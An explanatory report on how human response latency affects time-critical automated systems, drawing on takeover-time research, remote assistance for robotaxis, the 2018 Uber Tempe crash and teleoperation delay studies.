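# Human response latency in time-critical autonomous systems and how to test them

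## What is human response latency, and when does it matter?

Human response latency is the time a person takes to supply something an automated system needs, such as an approval, advice, or a hand on the steering wheel. The delay does little harm if nothing else changes in the meantime. It becomes a safety problem when the surroundings keep changing, as they do on a road or in orbit, because an action that would have prevented harm earlier may come too late.

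On 12 January 2026, for example, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The robotaxi stopped, as Texas law requires, and asked a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus before the reply arrived. The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash followed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the case.

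The NTSB's account doesn't say how long the wait was, and the clear error was in the answer itself. Delay may also have contributed, since an answer that was right for the scene the worker saw can still send a car past a bus if the scene has since changed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on letters from seven US companies about their remote staff, raised the question of whether the worker had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

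### Where the time goes

Response time is the whole interval from the machine's request until the person's input takes effect. If the machine makes no request, the interval starts at the first sign of danger. Several things have to happen within it, mostly one after another:

response time = detection + transmission + queue + noticing + understanding + deciding + sending the command + carrying it out

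In Austin, the car's software first had to detect a situation that it could not resolve alone. Its question then travelled to Michigan, where it may have waited behind questions from other cars. The worker had to notice the question, understand the scene and decide on a reply. The reply travelled back to the car, which acted on it by driving on. When the machine requests help, response time is measured from the request, after detection has ended. Slow detection therefore doesn't lengthen the response time, but it leaves the person less time to respond.

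The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating human error divides an operator's work in a similar way, into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Coordination is hardly needed when one worker responds to one car, but it can add a lot of time when several people must agree.

Transmission is the easiest part to measure. Link latency is the time a signal takes to travel one way between machine and person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for workers abroad, so a question and its answer spend roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. Latency can differ by direction. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that signals took 300 milliseconds from car to worker and 80 milliseconds back. If a worker needs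 five seconds to make sense of a junction, the round trip on even the slower Waymo link accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

Waiting for a busy or inattentive operator can add far more delay than the communication link. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators who each supervised several unmanned aircraft. They divided an aircraft's wait into three parts: the time the operator is busy with another aircraft, the time the operator takes to decide what to do and command it, and the time before the operator notices a problem. They estimated that noticing can take from seconds to minutes. Operators may be slow to notice because they are overloaded, or because they have little to do and are bored.

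These waits limit how many machines one person can look after. An older formula divided the time a machine can run unattended by the time the operator needs to deal with it, then added one. In an invented example where a machine can run unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could handle six machines. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the operator's time. If each problem also waits three minutes in a queue or unnoticed, the limit falls from six machines to three.

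In a simulated attack mission with four aircraft, predicted operator capacity fell by up to 67% when the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator was counted, mainly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention. The percentage is specific to that mission and its 2008 interface, but the mechanism is more general. Staffing that suits ordinary traffic can fail when many machines request help at once. This happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when a spike in requests from driverless cars created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

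### The basic condition

A person can prevent harm only if

response time < time available

where the time available runs from the request, or from the first sign of danger, to the last moment at which an action can still help. That moment comes before the harm itself, often well before it. A car needs road in which to brake, and a satellite needs time to move away from its old path.

Meeting the condition is necessary, but the answer must also still be right when it takes effect. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for showing remote workers how risk grows while they think, lists questions for which the safe answer changes during the delay. The safe answer to "Is it safe to merge in front of the blue car?" may be "proceed" when the worker reads the question and "yield" a little later. The paper defines the safety of a decision as the probability that the assisted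 car and the obstacles around it do not overlap at the moment of execution, which is the moment of the question plus the whole delay. A decision counts as safe if that probability stays above a chosen threshold. In driving simulations with a simulated human delay, the system cut collision rates to about a ninth of those of a version that ignored the delay. These simulations do not show how real workers would use the display.

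### What happens if the person stays silent

Designers can place the person at different points in the chain, and each choice gives silence a different meaning.

Under **approval before action**, the machine does nothing new until a person agrees. The Austin car in effect worked this way, standing still until the answer came. Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities commission, says that its cars wait at dark traffic lights until remote workers deal with their requests for confirmation, which "usually happens promptly". This arrangement prevents hasty action by the machine, but it adds the full response time to every request. It also requires that doing nothing new is safe for a while, which is usually true for a car stopped at the kerb but not for one approaching a lane closure at speed. In the second case, the design needs a fallback, meaning something that the machine does by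 itself if no answer arrives in time.

With a **veto**, the machine announces an action and carries it out at a set time unless a person stops it. For example, if software schedules a satellite manoeuvre for six o'clock and the operator who could cancel it is asleep, the manoeuvre happens anyway. A slow response no longer delays a good action, but it also means a bad one goes ahead. Designers still have to consider the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell also tested a highly automated system of "management by exception", a related idea in which the operator steps in only when something needs correcting, and failure to notice still reduced the predicted capacity by 36%.

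With **automatic action and later review**, the machine acts at once and people examine the result afterwards. In a Santa Monica, California, collision described by the NTSB, a driverless car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. No remote worker could have braked in the time available. Later review can still limit the consequences of the machine's decision and improve the next one.

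One vehicle may use all of these arrangements within a minute. For example, a car that waits for advice at a junction will still brake by itself for a pedestrian.

### Who is supposed to respond in a car

SAE International's standard for road vehicles, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines levels of automation by the roles expected of the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. Three of these levels matter for response time.

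At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time. The driver cannot count on a warning, so response latency runs from the first sign of danger. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within limited conditions and the driver is expected to respond when prompted, according to *Levels of Automation*, an industry summary from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Response latency at this level runs from that prompt, called the takeover request, and the driver may have been reading until it came.

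A Level 4 system must also be able to handle its own failures by bringing the car to a safe stop without a driver, though only within the area and conditions its makers designed it for. In principle, then, avoiding a crash does not depend on anyone's reaction. Yet a remote worker's answer preceded an illegal manoeuvre by the Austin car, which Waymo describes as Level 4. Waymo says that its cars can reject such advice. The level determines whether the system or a person must respond in an emergency, but not how much a remote worker's answer can influence ordinary driving.

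### A car at 30 metres per second

A stopping-distance example shows why a few seconds of delay matter. A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and its driver needs 2.7 seconds from the takeover request until the brakes act. This is close to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites from an earlier analysis of published experiments. The example assumes that the car holds its speed while the driver responds and then brakes at a steady 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road.

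- Distance before braking starts: 30 × 2.7 = 81 m
- Distance while braking: 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 m
- Total: about 145 m

The driver's response uses more road than the brakes do. Each further 100 milliseconds adds 3 m, wherever in the chain the delay arises.

Three extra metres of stopping distance matter because a braking car is still moving fairly fast just before it stops. If an obstacle is exactly 145 m ahead and the driver responds 100 milliseconds late, the car hits it at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). If the response is a full second late, the impact speed is about 20 m/s (74 km/h). The time available to respond is the distance to the obstacle minus the 64 m needed for braking, divided by the car's speed of 30 m/s. An obstacle 200 m ahead therefore leaves about 4.5 seconds, although the car would take 6.7 seconds to reach it at constant speed.

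A designer can give the driver more time to respond by making the car slow down as soon as it issues the takeover request, so that it covers less ground while the driver looks up.

### Why averages mislead

The 2.7 seconds in the example is an average, and many drivers take longer. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. They warn that designing around the mean risks leaving slower drivers too little time to act.

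A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, has this shape. A hypothetical median of 2.5 seconds and standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale give a mean of about 2.8 seconds. With these values, the share of late responses depends on the time available as follows.

| Time available | Share of responses that come too late | Distance covered in that time at 30 m/s |
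|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | about 40% | 85 m |
| 5 s | about 8% | 150 m |
| 7 s | about 2% | 210 m |
| 10 s | about 0.3% | 300 m |

Over 10,000 takeover requests, about 200 drivers (2%) would not have responded after seven seconds, and nearly 30 would not have responded after ten. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put about 0.3% of responses beyond seven seconds and only about one in a million beyond ten. An engineer who measured the mean and spread correctly but assumed a normal distribution would therefore underestimate the number of responses slower than ten seconds by a factor of more than two thousand.

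The time available varies too. Nuclear engineers have long had to judge whether a control-room crew can finish a task before a limit passes, and *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) notes that they typically use a single figure for the time required, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. A single figure can hide the risk from variation in crews and plant conditions. The alternative is to treat the time required and the time available as distributions and calculate the probability that the first exceeds the second. The NRC has paid a national laboratory to study this calculation.

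For the illustrative driver, the probability of a late response is 0.3% when the time available is fixed at 10 seconds. If the time available instead varies independently around a median of 10 seconds, with the same logarithmic spread of 0.5, the probability rises to about 2.5%, even though neither median has changed. The extra failures occur when a fairly slow response coincides with a fairly short deadline.

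### What waiting buys

So far we have treated delay only as harmful, which is nearly right for a moving car. With an obstacle 200 m ahead at 30 m/s, a driver who brakes at once can stop with a gentle 2.3 m/s². After three seconds, stopping in time takes 4.1 m/s². After five seconds it would take 9 m/s², more than the hard braking assumed above, and only steering could still avoid the collision. The driver may see the obstacle better by then but can do less about it. Delay is less of a problem for a car that has already stopped. If the car in Austin had stayed where it was, the bus would eventually have folded in its stop arms, which would have settled whether the car could pass, and the wait would have held up some traffic.

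Satellite operators often face this second kind of wait, on a much longer timescale. The first warning of a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, may come days ahead and rest on an uncertain forecast of their positions. New tracking data usually reduce that uncertainty as the approach nears. Waiting therefore lets an operator decide with better information, and may avoid using fuel on an unnecessary manoeuvre. The operator must still decide early enough to plan the manoeuvre, send the commands and let the satellite drift clear of its old path.

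## How long does a driver need to take back control?

The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds used in the stopping-distance example is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Averages in individual experiments range from less than one second to almost twenty, and a driver who has begun to steer may still not know what is in the next lane. Some failures also occur without a takeover request, so the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

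### From the request to stable driving

A takeover request usually means that the automation is nearing a limit, such as a blocked lane or a stretch of road without lane markings. The car sounds a tone or shows a message, and it may start to slow down. A driver who has been watching a video then has several things to do, some of them at the same time:

1. look up from the video and find the road ahead
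2. put down anything they are holding, and move their hands and feet to the controls
3. work out what the problem is and where the other vehicles are
4. decide whether to brake, steer or stay in lane
5. make a first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake pedal
6. complete the manoeuvre and settle into steady driving

Takeover time ends at step 5. Researchers need a rule for telling deliberate movements from accidental ones, and many have adopted the one Gold, Damböck and colleagues set for their experiment in *Take over!* (2013). Under this rule, an input is deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal by 10%. Smaller steering movements only steady the car, and lighter braking hardly slows it.

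Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues rejected that definition for their 2026 review of 100 articles. They cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position changed little between situations, perhaps because this movement is close to a reflex. The time needed to understand the scene does vary, and a hands-on-wheel measure can miss it because a driver may grip the wheel before knowing whether the next lane is free.

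### What two extra seconds bought

Gold and colleagues tested what drivers do with a longer time budget. In a motion-based simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the automation drove. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it alerted them, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded just as the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal crashed cars in the lane. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same road manually, without any warning. The analysis covered 28 of the automated drives and 13 of the manual ones.

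| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean takeover time (whichever came first) | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Mean acceleration during the response | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same for drivers who had been driving manually | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

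Drivers given two more seconds reacted about 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. They braked less often, and more of them just steered around the wreck. In the 5-second group, three drivers made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

The acceleration figures combine braking and cornering, and measure how close a car came to the limit of its tyres' grip. Drivers who had just taken over reached accelerations two to three times as high as those of drivers who had been driving all along. Lack of time does not fully explain this, because the 7-second group had more time left for its manoeuvre than the manual drivers in the 5-second condition, yet still manoeuvred more harshly. Gold and colleagues attribute the difference to the drivers' poorer knowledge of the traffic around them. Few drivers in either automated group looked over their shoulder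 before changing lanes. The middle lane was always empty in this experiment, but if a car had been in the blind spot, a driver who took over quickly could still have hit it.

The difference in harshness between the two time budgets was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few drivers. The participants were also young, averaging about 28, and all worked for a car manufacturer. The experiment is good evidence that distracted drivers perform worse than attentive ones even with 7 seconds' notice, but it cannot show how many seconds would be enough.

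### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall average is the 2.72 seconds cited earlier, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The tasks at the two extremes were very different. In one of the fastest, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, so participants had no reason to respond quickly.

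The researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across all the experiments, and fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of information. Comparisons within an experiment are the best evidence of cause, but only 4 to 17 experiments per factor included them. Correlations across experiments draw on far more data but can mislead. For example, experiments without any takeover request had a shorter average time (2.40 seconds) than experiments with one (2.75 seconds). But in experiments that tested both, drivers were about 0.6 seconds faster with a request. Experiments without a request more often involved Level 2 automation, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road.

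The statistical model indicates roughly how large each effect is. Its baseline is an urgent takeover from Level 3 automation or higher, with an audible request, a driver doing a hands-free visual task, and no other traffic to consider.

| Change to the baseline | Predicted mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
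| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Using a handheld device was among the factors that delayed takeover most in all three analyses, and it added 1.33 seconds on average in the experiments that tested it directly. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that moving the arms from a task to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

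Drivers also got faster with practice, taking over about a second sooner the second time in an experiment. Most of the 129 experiments tested each person in several conditions, so their averages probably describe drivers who are better prepared than an owner whose car has driven itself without incident for months.

Age had no clear effect. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, older drivers were slower to take back control than younger ones (4.33 seconds against 3.61 after reading), but another experiment found no significant difference. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

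The time budget had the largest influence on takeover time. Within experiments, drivers with a longer budget took 1.35 seconds longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues draw on research on ordinary braking, which distinguishes how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. They may therefore take longer because they are being careful, or respond quickly because they are alarmed. The researchers advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design goal in itself, and would prefer sensors that detect problems earlier.

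The analysis by Zhang and colleagues has limits that matter for safety. Only five of the experiments used real cars. Some experiments left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages look better than they should. The data are group averages, but crashes come from the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

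### How slow is a slow driver?

The averages still contain some information about slow responses. In the experiments that reported both mean and median takeover times, the mean was about 12% higher, close to the gap in the earlier lognormal example. Experiments with longer average takeover times also tended to have more variation between drivers.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how much takeover times vary. Most earlier research had placed drivers in emergencies. They argued that routine takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit, would be more frequent and had received little study. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control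 when there was no danger ahead. The task made responses slower and more variable.

The slowest driver, who took 25 seconds, might have been faster in an emergency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. On the other hand, The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests in the 2017 experiment came every 30 to 45 seconds. Some drivers were slow even though they had good reason to expect the next request, so a driver who has not heard one for weeks could be slower.

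Eriksson and Stanton warned against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice a routine takeover needs. They also wanted designers to plan for the full range of response times, according to the University of Southampton news release *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). This is easy for a motorway exit, which is known many kilometres ahead, so the car can ask the driver early. Designers have much less freedom to choose the notice period when an obstacle appears unexpectedly.

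### Choosing a time budget

Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments with distracted drivers, but the budgets suggested in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. Those experiments differed in their participants, traffic conditions and criteria for success. In one, the goal was a budget that was safe without wasting time, and the result was 10 seconds. In another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also made a difference in one of the studies, where 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

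Liang and colleagues propose thinking of the budget as two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to carry out the manoeuvre after the first deliberate input. One estimate of a typical buffer uses ten experiments that suggested a time budget and also reported takeover times. It subtracts the average or median takeover time in each experiment from the suggested budget. For Gold and colleagues, this gives 7 − 2.89 = 4.11 seconds. Across the ten experiments, the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds, for a total budget of about 8.7 seconds.

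The 6-second mean is a useful reminder that the buffer can be more than twice as long as the takeover time, but it is weak evidence for a universal rule. The ten buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds, and leaving out the highest lowers the mean to 5.3 seconds.

The suggested budgets also have problems. In eight of the ten experiments, the suggested budget was the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 and finds 7 better cannot show whether 9 would be better still. Three of the suggestions were minimums, such as "at least 7 seconds", but the calculation treats them as exact values. The subtraction also uses a typical driver's takeover time, and a driver who needs 6 seconds would have only 2.7 seconds left from an 8.7-second budget. A study that tested buffers directly gives a more concrete figure, though only for its own conditions. Of the 3, 4, 5 and 6-second buffers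 it tested, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the study's chosen limit.

Liang and colleagues suggest that a car can ask the driver to take over too early. They sketch the relation between time budget and outcome as an upside-down U. Outcomes are poor when drivers have too little time, improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, and then decline slowly. A driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

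The curve is a hypothesis, and the authors call for simulator experiments to test it. Its rising side has good support. The falling side depends partly on what counts as an outcome, because the authors combine safety with comfort and efficiency. The research they cite mostly shows that safety stops improving with very long budgets, not that it gets worse. For a designer mainly concerned with avoiding crashes, a budget that is somewhat too long is therefore probably a smaller mistake than one that is too short.

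### Can the car adapt to the driver?

Since no fixed time budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues favour adaptive ones. The car would predict how long this driver will need in this situation, add a buffer, and request a takeover that far ahead. An alert driver on an empty road might get 7 seconds, while someone reading a tablet in heavy traffic might get 12. The idea is sensible, but it depends on predicting takeover time, which researchers have so far measured only after the driver has taken over.

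Liang and colleagues compare the information that a car could use for its prediction. Research widely supports using data about traffic, road conditions and the automation itself, as well as data from sensors in the steering wheel and pedals. These sensors show directly whether the driver is ready to act, but a driver who is using the automation as intended may not be touching the wheel or pedals. Cameras can show where the driver is looking, which strongly predicts a delayed response, though poor lighting or an obstructed view can stop them from working. Wearable devices that track heart rate might reveal mental workload, but movement disturbs their signals.

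Takeover times vary a lot between people, even after accounting for a good set of predictors. In one experiment, young drivers in light traffic with no other task all heard the same takeover request, and their takeover times averaged 2.58 seconds with a standard deviation of almost a second. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between experiments that their model could not explain. They suspect these come from factors that studies seldom record, such as fatigue, alcohol and the loudness of the request.

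The prediction is also partly circular, because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so their takeover time depends on the budget the car chooses. A model trained on 5-second takeovers like those in the BMW simulator would predict a response after 2.1 seconds. If the car then allowed 7 seconds, the average response would come after 2.9 seconds, leaving the driver less buffer than planned. To correct for this, the model would need training data from drivers under many different budgets.

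Adaptive timing also doesn't help if the car detects the problem late. A sensor that can detect a stationary obstacle 180 metres away gives at most 6 seconds' notice at 30 m/s, so a driver who needs 12 seconds would not have enough time. The car would have to slow down or avoid the obstacle itself. It also needs a fallback for a driver who never responds. A later section describes the UN rules for this case.

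### When there is no request

All of these budgets assume that the automation detects when it needs help. If it overlooks an obstacle or misjudges where a pedestrian is going, it may not issue a request. The experiments offer limited guidance for this case. The model's short average of 1.62 seconds for Level 2 comes from participants who had to monitor the road and could expect something to happen, so it is a poor guide to how quickly someone who has stopped paying attention would respond. In the few experiments that tested it, drivers whose eyes were closed when the takeover began were about 1.2 seconds slower than alert drivers, even with something to wake them.

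Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth asked participants to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. A road is more varied to watch than a dial, so the half-hour figure may not carry over to driving. The basic difficulty still applies, because most of the time nothing happens and a lapse usually has no consequences.

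Lisanne Bainbridge built on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Gold and colleagues cite among the work that revealed such effects in other industries. She describes designers who automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. One of these is to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. People do this poorly, since even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for long when little happens. Operators also lose skill when they rarely control the process by hand, yet the automation tends to fail in difficult situations.

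Drivers find it harder to stay ready to take over as automation improves, because someone whose system fails once a year has more reason to relax than someone whose system fails every ten minutes. Designers can train drivers, keep them involved or check their attention, but telling them to watch the road isn't enough on its own.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and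 an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser-based sensor, detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
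| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
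| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
| about 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

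The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early but failed to predict that she would cross. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

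Uber's engineers introduced the one-second suppression because they worried about false alarms, which could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The operator received no signal that the suppression had begun. When the second ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

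A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the SUV about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second suppression began. Stopping at the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres, but full braking would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. The suppression removed a chance to reduce the harm, but the system's failure to predict the pedestrian's path during the 4.4 seconds it tracked her mattered more.

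The Volvo's collision-avoidance system might have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's automation was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, automatic braking 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations, because the slower SUV gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

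At about 20 m/s, the SUV needed roughly 29 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver had to brake at least 1.4 seconds before impact. That left around 4 seconds after the first radar detection to start braking. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator looked down just before that period started and looked up after it had ended. She began steering about one second after looking up, which is fast compared with the takeover experiments, so nearly all of the fatal delay was the time she took to notice the danger.

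The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She was distracted throughout the trip, which fits automation complacency better than the gradual decline in attention that Mackworth measured. Automation complacency is the NTSB's term for people monitoring a system less because it usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test vehicles had covered it about 50,000 times.

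The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice her distraction. The company could review video of its operators after each trip but rarely did.

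### Monitoring the person who monitors

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB considered these changes a first step toward correcting the company's poor oversight. Drivers of Level 2 cars have the same duty to watch the road but usually have no trained colleague beside them, so a camera that tracks their eyes or head is the closest substitute.

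In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues give qualified support to such cameras. They describe visual attention as a strong predictor of response delay, and in one passage call it consistently validated and ready for use. But their comparison table rates the evidence as "emerging", which they define as a field without standard measurement methods or a clear scientific consensus. They recommend combining several kinds of measurement to reduce false detections. Their review concerns Level 3, where the aim is to predict how quickly a driver will respond to a request to take over. In a Level 2 car, the camera has to keep the driver watching the road before anything goes wrong, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

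The timing of the warning also matters. Suppose a camera in the Tempe vehicle had sounded an alert whenever the operator looked away for 3 seconds. The alert would have come 3 seconds before the impact. If she had taken one second to look up and another to brake, she would have started braking one second before the impact, too late to stop. An alert after 2 seconds would have left just enough time, but it would also have sounded more often, and drivers may learn to ignore a warning they hear every few minutes.

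## What happens when a driverless car waits for a remote worker?

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so human help usually has to reach it over a mobile network. How much the network delay matters depends mainly on what the remote worker does. In remote driving, the worker controls the steering, brakes or accelerator, and has to see the result of each movement on a screen before making the next. In remote assistance, the worker answers a question or suggests a path while the car's software keeps driving. A network delay of a third of a second can make a remotely driven car hard to keep in its lane, but it adds little to an answer that takes several seconds. The larger risks of remote assistance are long queues and wrong or outdated answers.

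Most US companies say that they offer only assistance. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot steer it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The senator's office released letters from six other companies with Aurora's, and most of them describe the same limit. Tesla is the clear exception, because its workers may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

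### Why delay makes a car weave

Suppose a remotely driven car has drifted left and is moving back towards the centre of its lane at 1 m/s sideways. The remote driver straightens the wheel when the screen shows the car in the centre. If the video arrives 300 milliseconds late and the command takes another 100 milliseconds, the car is 40 cm past the centre when its wheels respond. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so this overshoot uses almost half of the margin. The driver then sees the car too far to the right, steers left and overshoots again. If each swing is wider than the last, the car eventually leaves its lane.

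Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, model the problem as a control loop with two delays. If the video takes τ_v to reach the driver and the command takes τ_c to reach the car, the steering at time t responds to the road as the camera saw it at

t − τ_v − τ_c

The worker's reaction time adds to both delays. Driving slowly helps because the car moves less during the delay. In 400 milliseconds, a car travels 12 m at 30 m/s, compared with 1.8 m at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. Waymo's tool also holds the steering at fixed angles, so the worker doesn't make continuous corrections that could build up and swing the car from side to side.

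### How much delay is too much for remote driving?

People often quote 300 milliseconds as the point at which remote driving becomes dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey attributes this figure to *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a study of 28 people in a driving simulator. Delay worsened the participants' driving and their subjective ratings. An experiment like this can't establish a latency below which remote driving on public roads is safe, and we can learn little from it about workers who only give advice.

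Khalil and Kwon used a software controller instead of a person so that differences in human reactions would not affect the results. The controller steered a simulated car using delayed camera images, aiming for 30 km/h on routes with bends and right-angle turns. The researchers ran each combination of delays 30 times.

| Median video delay | Median command delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 10 ms | 100% |
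| 136 ms | about 10 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | about 10 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | about 10 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% |

The car completed far fewer runs once the video delay passed about 140 milliseconds. The paper's abstract places the drop between 150 and 225 milliseconds, but those figures exclude the 62 milliseconds of delay already in the system. The total delay seems to have mattered more than where it arose. The car completed 11 of 30 runs with delays of 287 and 10 milliseconds (297 in total), and 9 of 30 with delays of 211 and 83 milliseconds (294 in total).

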